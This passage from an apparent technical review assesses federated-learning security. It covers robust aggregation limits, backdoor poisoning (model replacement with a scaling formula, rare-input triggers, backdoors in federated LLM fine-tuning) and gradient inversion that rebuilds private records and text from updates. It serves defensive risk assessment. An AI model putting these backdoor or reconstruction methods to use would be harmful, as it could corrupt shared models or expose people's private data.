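Suppose five clients send 1.0, five send −1.0, and one group is malicious. The right answer is the value the honest group sent, but the server can't tell from the ten numbers which group that is. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious because no robust rule can work otherwise. A server can overcome this limit only with other information, such as a trusted dataset or knowledge of who the clients are.

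Even when attackers control fewer than half of the clients, uneven data leave an error that no rule can remove. Suppose the clients are hospitals, and eight send 1.0 while two send −1.0. If the two are attackers, the right answer is 1.0. If they are honest but have different patients, the right answer is the mean of all ten, 0.6. The server can't tell which case it is in, so any answer it gives will be off by at least 0.2 in one of them. Collecting more records from each hospital wouldn't help, because the hospitals would still have different patients.

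More records do help when all clients draw from the same distribution. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that even then no method can get the error below roughly

α/√r + 1/√(r × n)

where α is the share of bad clients, r is the number of records per client and n is the number of clients. The formula leaves out constants and applies to models with a simple bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks don't have. With 100 clients, 600 records each and 20% bad clients, the first term is 0.0082 and the second is 0.0041, so the attackers account for two-thirds of the total. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term if the share of attackers stays the same. Yin and colleagues showed that the trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median when each client has enough records.

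That result relies on fairly strong assumptions about how gradients vary. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under weaker assumptions. In the worst case, the error that attackers can cause when the server uses the median or trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which the best available methods avoid. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the difference is a factor of 100.

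Guarantees also weaken well before half the clients are bad. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly altered Krum with f bad clients out of n. It bounds the squared error by the honest clients' average squared distance from their own mean, multiplied by 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 100 clients, the multiplier is 8 if 20 are bad, 18 if 40 are bad, and 153 if 49 are bad. The actual error may be much smaller than this upper limit. But the bound reaches zero only if the honest clients agree completely, which they won't when their data differ. Noise added for privacy widens the spread further.

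Sampling clients creates another problem, because a minority of the whole federation can make up half or more of the clients in one round. If 20% of the clients in a very large federation are bad and the server picks ten at random, at least five of them will be bad in about 3% of rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that a method can be robust while sampling clients if it clips gradient differences, which limits how far such a round can move the model. Larger samples also help, because these rounds quickly become very unlikely as the sample grows.

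### Attacks and defences over many rounds

The rules described so far apply to each round separately, but the damage accumulates across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because malicious clients coordinated only within a round. Updates that push the model in different directions partly cancel out. A hundred pushes of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.1, while a hundred in the same direction add up to 1.0. PoisonedFL keeps the direction of its updates consistent from round to round, and it doesn't need access to honest clients' data or updates. A defence that looks acceptable after one round, or after a short test, may therefore fail over a full training run.

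Attackers can also vary their behaviour to avoid detection. Li and colleagues describe an on-off form of label flipping in which a client behaves well until the server trusts it, poisons the model for a while, and then behaves well again to restore its reputation. *XFED* (2026) removes the need for malicious clients to collude, which matters because several defences look for suspiciously similar updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) concludes from existing attacks that harmful updates can have plausible values, distances or directions, so they need not be obvious outliers.

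Newer defences therefore look beyond the distances between updates. *FedGraM* (2025) is one of several defences that give the server its own trusted data, but it aims to relax the usual requirements for that data. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) has the server switch between several existing defences and uses differences between clients as a measure of what attackers can do. The paper also introduces an attack, Trapsetter, that lowers accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with earlier attacks, and warns against treating existing defences as secure.

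A defence can also follow each client over time. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026), every client reports its training loss, a measure of the model's error on its own data. The server reduces a client's weight if the loss jumps or stays flat at a high value. It then keeps the weight low for several rounds, which is a sensible answer to on-off attackers. In the experiment, accuracy on handwritten digits was 84% with the defence and 41% with FedAvg.

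This evidence is weak, however. The experiment had five clients, one attacker and 20 rounds, and Bhaskar and colleagues didn't compare their method with the median or the trimmed mean. Their attacker falsified its reported loss, which ordinary FedAvg doesn't use, and they don't explain why FedAvg's accuracy fell so far. An attacker that sent a harmful update with a believable loss might go undetected.

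The server may detect malicious clients only after their poisoned updates have already shaped the model. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) addresses this problem. Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it stops training, excludes them and tries to remove their past influence from the model without retraining it from scratch. The repair depends on identifying the right clients, since wrongly flagging an honest one would erase what the model learned from it.

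## Judging backdoors and how many clients an attacker needs

To plant a backdoor, a malicious client trains its copy of the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that pair the attacker's chosen feature with a false label. The ordinary examples keep the model accurate at its proper task, while the mislabelled ones teach it a second task, such as labelling cars with racing stripes as birds.

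Ordinary test accuracy barely reflects the backdoor task, as with the face-recognition system that admitted anyone in a polka-dot bow. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found only 21 cars with racing stripes in CIFAR10. An operator could find such a backdoor by testing striped cars separately, but would first have to guess that stripes were the feature to test.

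### How one update can replace the model

Plain averaging dilutes a backdoor if the attacker sends the update from its training unchanged. Suppose ten clients with equal weight take part in a round, and one parameter of the shared model is 1.00. Training is almost finished, so the nine honest updates roughly cancel out. The parameter is 1.50 in the attacker's backdoored model, so the attacker sends an update of +0.50. That update gets a tenth of the weight, so the shared parameter moves only to about 1.05, and later honest training may undo even that.

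If the attacker multiplies its update by ten and sends +5.00, the average becomes +0.50 and the parameter moves to 1.50. The same happens to every other parameter, so the shared model becomes the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement. Under plain averaging, the attacker sends

update = (X − G) / w

where G is the current shared model, X is the attacker's model and w is the attacker's weight in the average. Blanchard and colleagues had already proved that one client can force an average to any value if it knows the other updates. Near the end of training, the attacker hardly needs to know them, because they nearly cancel.

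Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One malicious update in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. Ordinary data poisoning failed in the same test. Model replacement also planted ten backdoors at the same time in a next-word prediction model. Immediately after the attack, each backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, and accuracy on the main task had fallen by less than 1%.

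The word-prediction experiment had about 80,000 clients, each a real Reddit user, and 100 took part in each round. Eight malicious clients, or 0.01%, were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. With random selection, the server would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so this result depends on the strength of a single scaled update. The size of the advantage over data poisoning is less certain. Data poisoning needed 400 malicious clients for the same effect according to the introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to the results section.

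### What clipping changes

Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length. If the limit in the ten-client example is 0.50, and this parameter is the only one that changes, clipping cuts the attacker's +5.00 to +0.50. The parameter then moves to 1.05, as it did without scaling. One attacker can move the average by at most a tenth of the limit, however large the update, so two attackers in the same round could move it by up to two-tenths.

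With clipping, the attacker has to take part repeatedly, and its success depends on how often it does so and how quickly honest training undoes its work. Suppose each appearance adds 0.05 and honest training removes 2% of the accumulated change in every round. An attacker present in every round would reach the +0.50 it needs after 12 rounds. An attacker present in one round out of ten would never get above about 0.27. In real models the change doesn't fade at such a steady rate, but the example shows why an experiment that puts an attacker in every round can exaggerate the danger.

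Clipping doesn't rule out a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with added noise, some backdoors still worked when attackers supplied 50 of the 1,000 updates in a round. Five of the ten backdoors they tried needed an update larger than the clipping limit.

### Triggers and rare inputs

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that sets it off. One common kind is an artificial pattern, such as a few altered pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker must then alter each input when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this kind of backdoor attack weaker than evasion, which needs no poisoning beforehand.

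A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene or the text itself, so people with no connection to the attacker can set it off. In the word-prediction experiment, the model learned to complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose, which could be a brand name. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also imagine a backdoor that makes cars classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign, without the attacker having to tamper with any billboards.

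Checking labels does not catch clean-label poisoning, which Raj and colleagues describe as an attack that leaves the labels correct and slightly changes the inputs. They judge it infeasible when clients' data are heterogeneous, which would rule it out in many real federations.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built backdoors from natural inputs that are easy to classify but rare. Malicious clients labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks in one experiment, and handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s in another. The standard test sets contained no such images, so test accuracy could not reveal the backdoor directly. Honest clients had no such images either, so their training did little to correct it. Across five tasks with images and text, the attacks worked when 0.5–1% of clients were malicious.

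The attacks weakened in all five tasks when honest clients held some of the same rare inputs with correct labels. This suggests that recruiting clients with varied data is a partial defence, although the backdoors remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples.

With careful tuning, the attackers' updates passed every defence that Wang and colleagues tried, including clipping and several robust aggregation rules. In these tests, an attacker took part exactly once every ten rounds. With ten clients per round, random selection would give the same frequency on average if 1% of clients were malicious, which is the share they claim.

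Some defences also excluded honest clients. When Wang and colleagues gave some of the Southwest photographs to ten honest clients, Krum, the rule that adopts a single update, never selected an update from any of them. In a separate test, Krum kept out the attacker but also rejected an honest client with 588 correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes, and the resulting model was poor at recognising those planes.

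Inspecting the finished model is difficult too. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a neural network agrees with the correct labelling on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, so a defender can still find particular backdoors. But a scan that finds nothing is evidence only about the kinds of trigger it looked for.

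### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest clients' training can overwrite a backdoor once the attacker stops. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly because the model was still changing a lot, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last. Backdoors triggered by common sentences faded sooner than those triggered by unusual ones, probably because the common sentences also appeared in honest clients' text.

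Later papers differ on how long backdoors last. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish and that model replacement is less realistic in practical systems. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, tested model replacement on two language tasks and found success rates above 95% that lasted for the 200 rounds after the attack ended. The number of attackers probably explains much of the difference. In the *BackFed* tests, 10% of all clients were malicious, and they attacked for 200 rounds and poisoned all their samples.

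*STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, found that backdoors lasted longer after occasional, gradual poisoning than after continuous poisoning. Once continuous poisoning stopped, the backdoor's success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds. After occasional poisoning, this took 250 rounds. In the most persistent case, the rate had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds. An operator who removes a malicious client should therefore keep testing the model for the backdoor, or return to a version from before the attack.

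### Backdoors in federated language models

Federations can also fine-tune a pretrained large language model. Clients commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. In the version that *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes, which trains models to follow instructions, the clients and the server exchange only these matrices.

The matrices are small compared with the model, but they are the part that changes its behaviour, so sending less data doesn't prevent a backdoor. *FedGraph* (2026) points out that a malicious client can choose the trigger, the proportion of poisoned examples, the training procedure and the update it uploads. It also describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored, so evidence from image classifiers may not be a reliable guide.

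*ProtegoFed* deals with poisoned examples scattered among many clients, where a single client may not have enough information to recognise them. This makes attackers harder to count, because an honest client that collects training text from public sources could unknowingly introduce poisoned examples without any device being compromised.

The server can also be the attacker. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server plants a backdoor in a federated question-answering model. The experiments used two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The attack became noticeably harder when the rank of the LoRA matrices, which determines their size, fell from 1,024 to 512. For an original matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that cuts the number of trainable values from 8.4 million to 4.2 million. Many systems use much lower ranks, which would probably make this attack harder still. Limiting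 the number of malicious clients would not help, because the server already controls the shared model.

### Testing backdoors under less ideal conditions

Chen and colleagues argue that many experiments exaggerate the danger by giving attackers favourable conditions. In March 2026 they used their test framework, TFLlib, to compare six backdoor attacks. Each test had 100 clients, of which 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round.

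| Type of data | Datasets | Model | Rounds | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR10 (photographs), FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | ResNet18 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Text | AGNews (news articles), IMDB (film reviews) | TinyBERT | 500 | 4 |
| Tables | Purchase100 (shopping histories), Texas100 (hospital records) | Simple neural network | 500 | 4 |

Four attacks ran on all six datasets:

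- **Replace** is model replacement.
- **EdgeCase** uses the rare inputs introduced by Wang and colleagues.
- **DBA** divides a trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part.
- **Neurotoxin** concentrates on parts of the model that honest training changes little.

The other two attacks, CerP and A3FL, were tested only on images. In CerP, malicious clients coordinate updates that look harmless individually. A3FL adapts its attack to the federation's defences.

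In the "ideal" setting, every client had a similar mix of data, the same computing power and a reliable connection. In the "practical" setting, the mix of labels varied between clients, weaker devices did less training and some uploads failed. FEMNIST kept its natural division by client in both settings.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate in the final round. Chen and colleagues instead use the last tenth of training, which is 200 rounds for images and 50 for the other data. They define two measures:

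BSA = average attack success rate over those rounds

BSV = √(average of (success rate in each round − BSA)²)

BSA stands for backdoor specificity accuracy and BSV for backdoor specificity variance, although the formula for BSV gives a standard deviation. If a backdoor works perfectly in every second round and fails completely in the others, its final success rate could be 100% or 0%, depending on when training stopped, but BSA and BSV would both be 50%. Two matching measures, ACC and ACCV, give the average and variation of accuracy on the main task over the same rounds. They show whether the attack causes damage that an operator would notice.

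In the ideal setting, several attacks had a BSA close to 100% on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results depended much more on the attack and the data. EdgeCase remained effective on the hospital records at every share of malicious clients, while DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin did much worse. On CIFAR10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had a high BSA.

Adding more attackers did not always improve the backdoor. On the shopping data, DBA reached a high BSA at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same share, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks with a high BSA also had a high BSV, especially on the image and tabular data, so their success varied greatly from round to round.

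These results support using several measures, but they don't establish why the practical setting was harder for attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to random selection and small numbers of attackers, but the two settings they list differ only in the data, devices and connections. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same division of CIFAR10 as the practical setting in 2018, with the same number of clients per round, and their attack succeeded almost every time. Uneven data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

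The results for Replace are particularly hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues rule out scaled updates as unrealistic because scaling harms accuracy on the main task, but scaling distinguishes model replacement from ordinary poisoning. They don't give the scaling factors they used, so the attack could have done poorly on tabular data because they tested a weak version of it.

The study is narrower than its general conclusions suggest. Every test used FedAvg without a defence, so the results can't show which attacks would still work against clipping or a robust aggregation rule. The framework includes attacks on overall accuracy, but Chen and colleagues left out those results as incomplete, and they did not test privacy attacks. The study is useful evidence that a backdoor's success varies with conditions, but it doesn't measure the total risk to a federation.

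### How often an attacker takes part

Chen and colleagues also use probability to argue that persistent attacks are unrealistic. They put the chance of attacking five rounds in a row at 0.001%. This is correct for one particular client with a 10% chance of selection in each round (0.1⁵ = 0.00001), but far too low for a group of attackers, since any of them can continue the attack.

The table shows the same calculation for the numbers of attackers in their experiment. The last column gives the average number of rounds before the first run of five.

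| Malicious clients out of 100 | Chance of at least one in a round | Chance of at least one in each of five given rounds | Average wait for a run of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 111,110 rounds |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | about 900 rounds |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 135 rounds |
| 7 | 53% | 4.3% | 48 rounds |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | 19 rounds |

In training that lasts 500 or 2,000 rounds, a run of five would be routine with ten malicious clients but would almost certainly not happen with one.

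They also consider an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round, and calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting them. That figure treats the ten selections as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. Without repeats, the attacker needs 69. The correction hardly affects their point that such an attack is unrealistic. But few attackers need four malicious clients in every round, and model replacement needs only one in a single round if the server doesn't clip updates.

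Random selection also doesn't reduce the attackers' average influence. If all clients have equal weight and an equal chance of selection, attackers who control 1% of clients will hold 1% of the weight on average over many rounds, whatever the size of a round. Smaller rounds include attackers less often but give each one a larger share of the weight. In Google's Gboard run with 6,500 phones per round, random selection would put at least one attacker in 48% of rounds even if only 0.01% of phones were malicious. Each attacker would send one of 6,500 updates, so clipping would leave it with very little influence.

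### How many attackers to expect

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider even 1% far too high for a large federation of consumer devices. They propose an upper limit of about 0.1% for attackers who can alter only the training data on a device, and 0.01% for those who can alter its updates. The second limit is lower because the attacker has to break into the device and control its software. Both limits are informed judgements based on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of real attackers.

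Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument mainly on cost. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker who controlled 25% of clients, as some experiments assume, would need 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would mean 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each, not counting the engineers needed to keep the attack working as the software changed. They add that anyone with that much access could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware.

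This argument is convincing for Gboard but weaker for smaller federations. In a federation of 1,000 devices, one device is 0.1% of the clients. An assessor should therefore estimate how many devices an attacker could control and convert that number into a percentage, instead of using 0.01% as a universal limit.

Institutions need a separate estimate. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider malicious updates unlikely in a federation of banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards lower the chance of an attack, but each institution still has a large weight in every round.

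Their experiments also concern attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show that production systems are safe from backdoors. With simple defences such as clipping, attackers who controlled 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. But a backdoor doesn't need to lower overall accuracy, and the one Wang and colleagues built evaded clipping with a similar share of attackers. When the production study used plain averaging, altered updates from just 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%.

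Evidence about backdoors is most limited for the conditions that a large, defended system would face. Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded with 0.01% of clients in a system without clipping, while Wang and colleagues overcame clipping with at least fifty times that share. An operator who clips updates and has good reason to expect very few attackers is probably much safer than either experiment suggests, although neither tested that combination.

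The assumption that few clients are compromised is becoming less safe as AI makes intrusion easier. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that combine automated hacking tools with cheap AI models. The agency also says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, so the assumption is weakest for federations whose devices are poorly maintained.

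## Judging whether training data can be rebuilt from updates

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training records from an update. Anyone who can read the update, usually the server, can attempt it, whereas poisoning requires a malicious client. An honest-but-curious server can attempt gradient inversion without altering the model, although a server that alters the model can often recover more.

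Estimates of this risk already influence real projects. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion could expose sensitive information in the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. Misjudging the risk can end useful work if the estimate is too high or expose patients if it is too low.

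### Why a gradient contains data

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a number called the bias. For three inputs, its total is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

During training, the client calculates how fast the model's loss changes as z changes. Call this number the neuron's error, c. A small change in w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, while a small change in b changes z by the same amount. The gradients are therefore

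gradient for each weight = c × the matching input value

gradient for the bias = c

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the input. Suppose a client trains on one record, (0.2, 0.7, −0.1), and the neuron's error is 0.5. The weight gradient is (0.10, 0.35, −0.05) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so the division recovers the record exactly. The server doesn't need to know the error beforehand, because the bias gradient equals it.

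Now suppose the client adds a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), with an error of −0.2.

| Source | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record | (0.10, 0.35, −0.05) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.7, −0.1) |
| Second record | (−0.12, −0.02, −0.08) | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) |
| Both together | (−0.02, 0.33, −0.13) | 0.3 | (−0.07, 1.10, −0.43) |

The server receives only the last row, and the result of the division resembles neither record. It equals five-thirds of the first record minus two-thirds of the second, so its middle value is higher than that of either record. Clients usually send the average over a batch instead of the sum, but averaging here halves both gradients and leaves the result unchanged.

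Records can sometimes be recovered even from a larger batch. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever z is negative. The neuron's error for that record is then also zero, so the record contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that record exactly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extended this method to records that share their neurons with others. In the example, suppose the server recovers the first record from a different neuron. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can calculate that this record contributed (0.10, 0.35, −0.05) and 0.5 to the mixed gradients. Subtracting these leaves the second row of the table, and division gives the second record.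 Each record recovered this way may allow the server to recover others.

The subtraction requires the record's label, which the server finds by trying every possible label and keeping the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate is a mixture and the server discards it. The attacker therefore knows which of its reconstructions are genuine.

### Rebuilding data by search

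Direct division returns the original record only if the network's first layer is fully connected, which is uncommon in image models. A more general method starts with random noise as a guess at the data. The attacker calculates the gradient the guess would produce, adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the client's, and repeats these two steps thousands of times.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, trace this approach to a 2019 attack by Zhu, Liu and Han. It looks for the input x and label y that minimise

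‖∇L(x, y) − g‖²

where g is the client's gradient and ∇L(x, y) is the gradient that the guess would produce. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues introduced a version that works better on larger images. It minimises

1 − cos(∇L(x, y), g) + λ × TV(x)

The cosine compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. The TV (total variation) term, weighted by λ, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Later attacks usually infer the labels first, often from the gradient of the last layer, and then search only for the images.

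The search gets harder as the number of unknown values grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and a batch of 64 such images has 9.6 million. Guo and colleagues tested the 2020 attack and found that its reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolution and more complex networks. A single image sent through ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 sent through the shallower ResNet-18. Trained models also leaked less than untrained ones, because different images produce more similar gradients once a model has learned its task.

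Repeated labels have a similar effect. With four CIFAR10 images in a batch, the structural similarity (SSIM) between originals and reconstructions was 0.74 when all the labels differed and 0.41 when they were all the same. Identical images have an SSIM of 1.

FedAvg gave partial protection. On small photographs, SSIM was 0.13 to 0.23 when the server treated a client's total change as a single gradient. It was 0.30 to 0.53 when the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes and could simulate the local training. Guo and colleagues consider even the better results unsatisfactory for an attacker. But an assessor should assume that the server knows these settings, since it normally supplies the training program.

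Other attacks add a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images, to limit the search to plausible ones. The results can look convincing without revealing anything about the client. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, one such attack still produced images of the right kind of object when given the label. A demonstration is therefore good evidence of leakage only if it recovers details of a particular record that the generator could not have supplied.

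### Two results that seem to conflict

Valadi and colleagues conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images by search from modern, performance-optimised models, even when the update comes from a single image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that such a server can recover 94–100% of ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128.

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages. In most tests the update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the label. They also tuned the attack for each model and, in the main ImageNet test, ran it 30 times per model from different starting points. The models included image classifiers and object detectors, which locate objects in a scene.

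| Model | Images | Batch size | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Some recognisable structure |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 2 | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T, adapted for small images | CIFAR10, 32 × 32 pixels | 1 | Accurate images |
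| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | CIFAR10, 32 × 32 pixels | 16 | Recognisable images |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | CIFAR10, 32 × 32 pixels | 16 | Nothing meaningful |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | COCO, everyday scenes | 1 | Noise or faint colour |

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth and width, so a small design choice can determine whether an attack works. Normalisation layers rescale the values that pass through a network. Batch normalisation, a common type, uses the mean and variance of the client's current batch in training mode and values fixed beforehand in inference mode. When clients trained in inference mode, the attack recovered images from the resistant ResNet-18 and faint structure from YOLOv8-nano. Valadi and colleagues suggest that training mode makes the search harder because the rescaling depends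 on the unknown image.

Training mode can also help the attacker if clients send back their updated running averages. With the usual settings,

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean

The server sent out the old average, so it can calculate the batch mean as 10 × new − 9 × old. If the average moved from 0.50 to 0.53, the client's batch mean was 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.80. Using these exact values improved reconstructions from the vulnerable ResNet-18, and the calculation uses only information that earlier attacks already had. The calculation is exact only when the client takes a single step.

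A failed search could mean that the gradient lacks the necessary information or that the search got stuck. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from noise to the true image and measured how well the gradients matched along the way. At each step, they checked whether any of ten random moves of the same length improved the match more than the move towards the true image. For the three object detectors in training mode, a random move did better in 88–97% of comparisons, so a search starting from noise had almost nothing to guide it towards the image. This is good evidence that a better search for the same kind of match would also fail on those detectors. This lack of guidance doesn't explain the ImageNet failures, because at 224 by 224 pixels the random moves never did better, even for models that resisted the attack.

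The ImageNet evidence has other weaknesses. It comes from one photograph, which Valadi and colleagues chose from five candidates because it was the easiest to recover from Swin-T, so another photograph might have leaked more from the other models. They also judged success partly by eye, which was reasonable because the structural similarity scores were close (0.34 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.39 for Swin-T) even though only the Swin-T image had recognisable structure. They excluded attacks that use generators or other learned knowledge of images, which they acknowledge can be considerably stronger.

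Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a much simpler network, with a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by an output layer. Its parameters were random, although their abstract calls it "honestly trained". The server recovered records exactly from one gradient, using division and subtraction. The table gives the share of each batch that the server recovered from an unaltered model.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
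|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers in street photographs | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Small pictures of clothing | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Readings from phone motion sensors | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |

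The claimed recovery rate of 94–100% for batches of up to 128 records therefore holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for image data in general. Recovery also falls steeply as the batch size rises from 128 to 256. The chain of subtractions can begin only if some neurons respond to a single record, and such neurons become rarer as the batch grows. In one test with 256 records, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes, then stopped with 61 recovered.

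The attack recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that typical records do not. Among the ImageNet photographs, these were often unusually dark ones. In a hospital, they could be the records of patients with rare conditions, for whom disclosure may be most harmful. An average recovery rate can therefore understate the risk to people with unusual records.

### What explains the gap

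Both papers studied updates from a single step, as in FedSGD, so the training scheme doesn't explain the difference between their results. Neither result applies directly to FedAvg.

The main cause is the first layer, which in the image models that Valadi and colleagues tested applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the image. The gradient sums the contributions from all those positions, so division would return a mixture of patches even if the batch contained a single image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave networks that begin with such convolutional layers to future work.

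Valadi and colleagues left out attacks based on division, partly because these typically require the server to alter the model, and Guo and colleagues assumed a malicious server for the same class of attack. The newer results show that such an attack can work without tampering if the network's first layer is fully connected, so an assessor who relied on either of the 2025 papers could overlook it.

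The effect of training is less clear. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used random parameters, which a federation sends out only in the first round of training from scratch. Training changes which records activate which neurons, so it could make records easier or harder to isolate. They also used 64-bit arithmetic. At lower precision, rounding errors might interrupt the chain of subtractions.

The two findings are therefore compatible. For a modern image model, Valadi and colleagues' results are the better guide unless the attacker has strong prior knowledge of the images. Few image models resemble the simpler network. At 224 by 224 pixels, its first layer alone would contain about 150 million weights, far more than is practical for a model trained on phones. Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't cover common medical-imaging models, which are often small networks that process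 low-resolution images and resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

For tables of numbers, such as bank or patient records, the result for fully connected networks is more relevant. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, point out that people tend to regard tabular data as less vulnerable because an attacker can't easily tell whether a reconstruction is correct. Unlike a badly reconstructed photograph, a badly reconstructed income record may look ordinary. An attack that recovers 10% of records is much more dangerous if the attacker knows which 10% are right.

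Diana and colleagues describe two earlier checks for tabular data. One is slow because it repeats the whole search ten to thirty times and treats the values that vary least as reliable. The other works only if a batch contains fewer records than each record has features. Trying each label against the bias gradient avoids both problems. However, records with few features are harder to isolate, so the result for motion sensors may not apply to a table with only a dozen columns.

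### Recovering text

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A search that makes small adjustments works poorly on text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. But every token comes from a known vocabulary, so the attacker can test them one by one.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The weight gradient of a layer that receives these embeddings consists of weighted sums of them. If a text has 100 tokens and each embedding has 768 numbers, the gradient spans at most 100 of the 768 dimensions. The embedding of any token the client used lies within that span, while an unused token's embedding almost certainly does not. DAGER, a 2024 attack, checks whether embeddings lie within the span to identify the tokens and their positions.

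Li and Li (2026) adapted the idea to larger batches in *SOMP*. Their attack shortlists likely tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences, and selects a few whose gradients add up to the client's gradient. They tested it on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, with every parameter trainable and the server following the protocol.

The hardest texts were film reviews of up to 512 tokens. Li and Li scored the results with ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words match the original. A perfect score is 100. The figures are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

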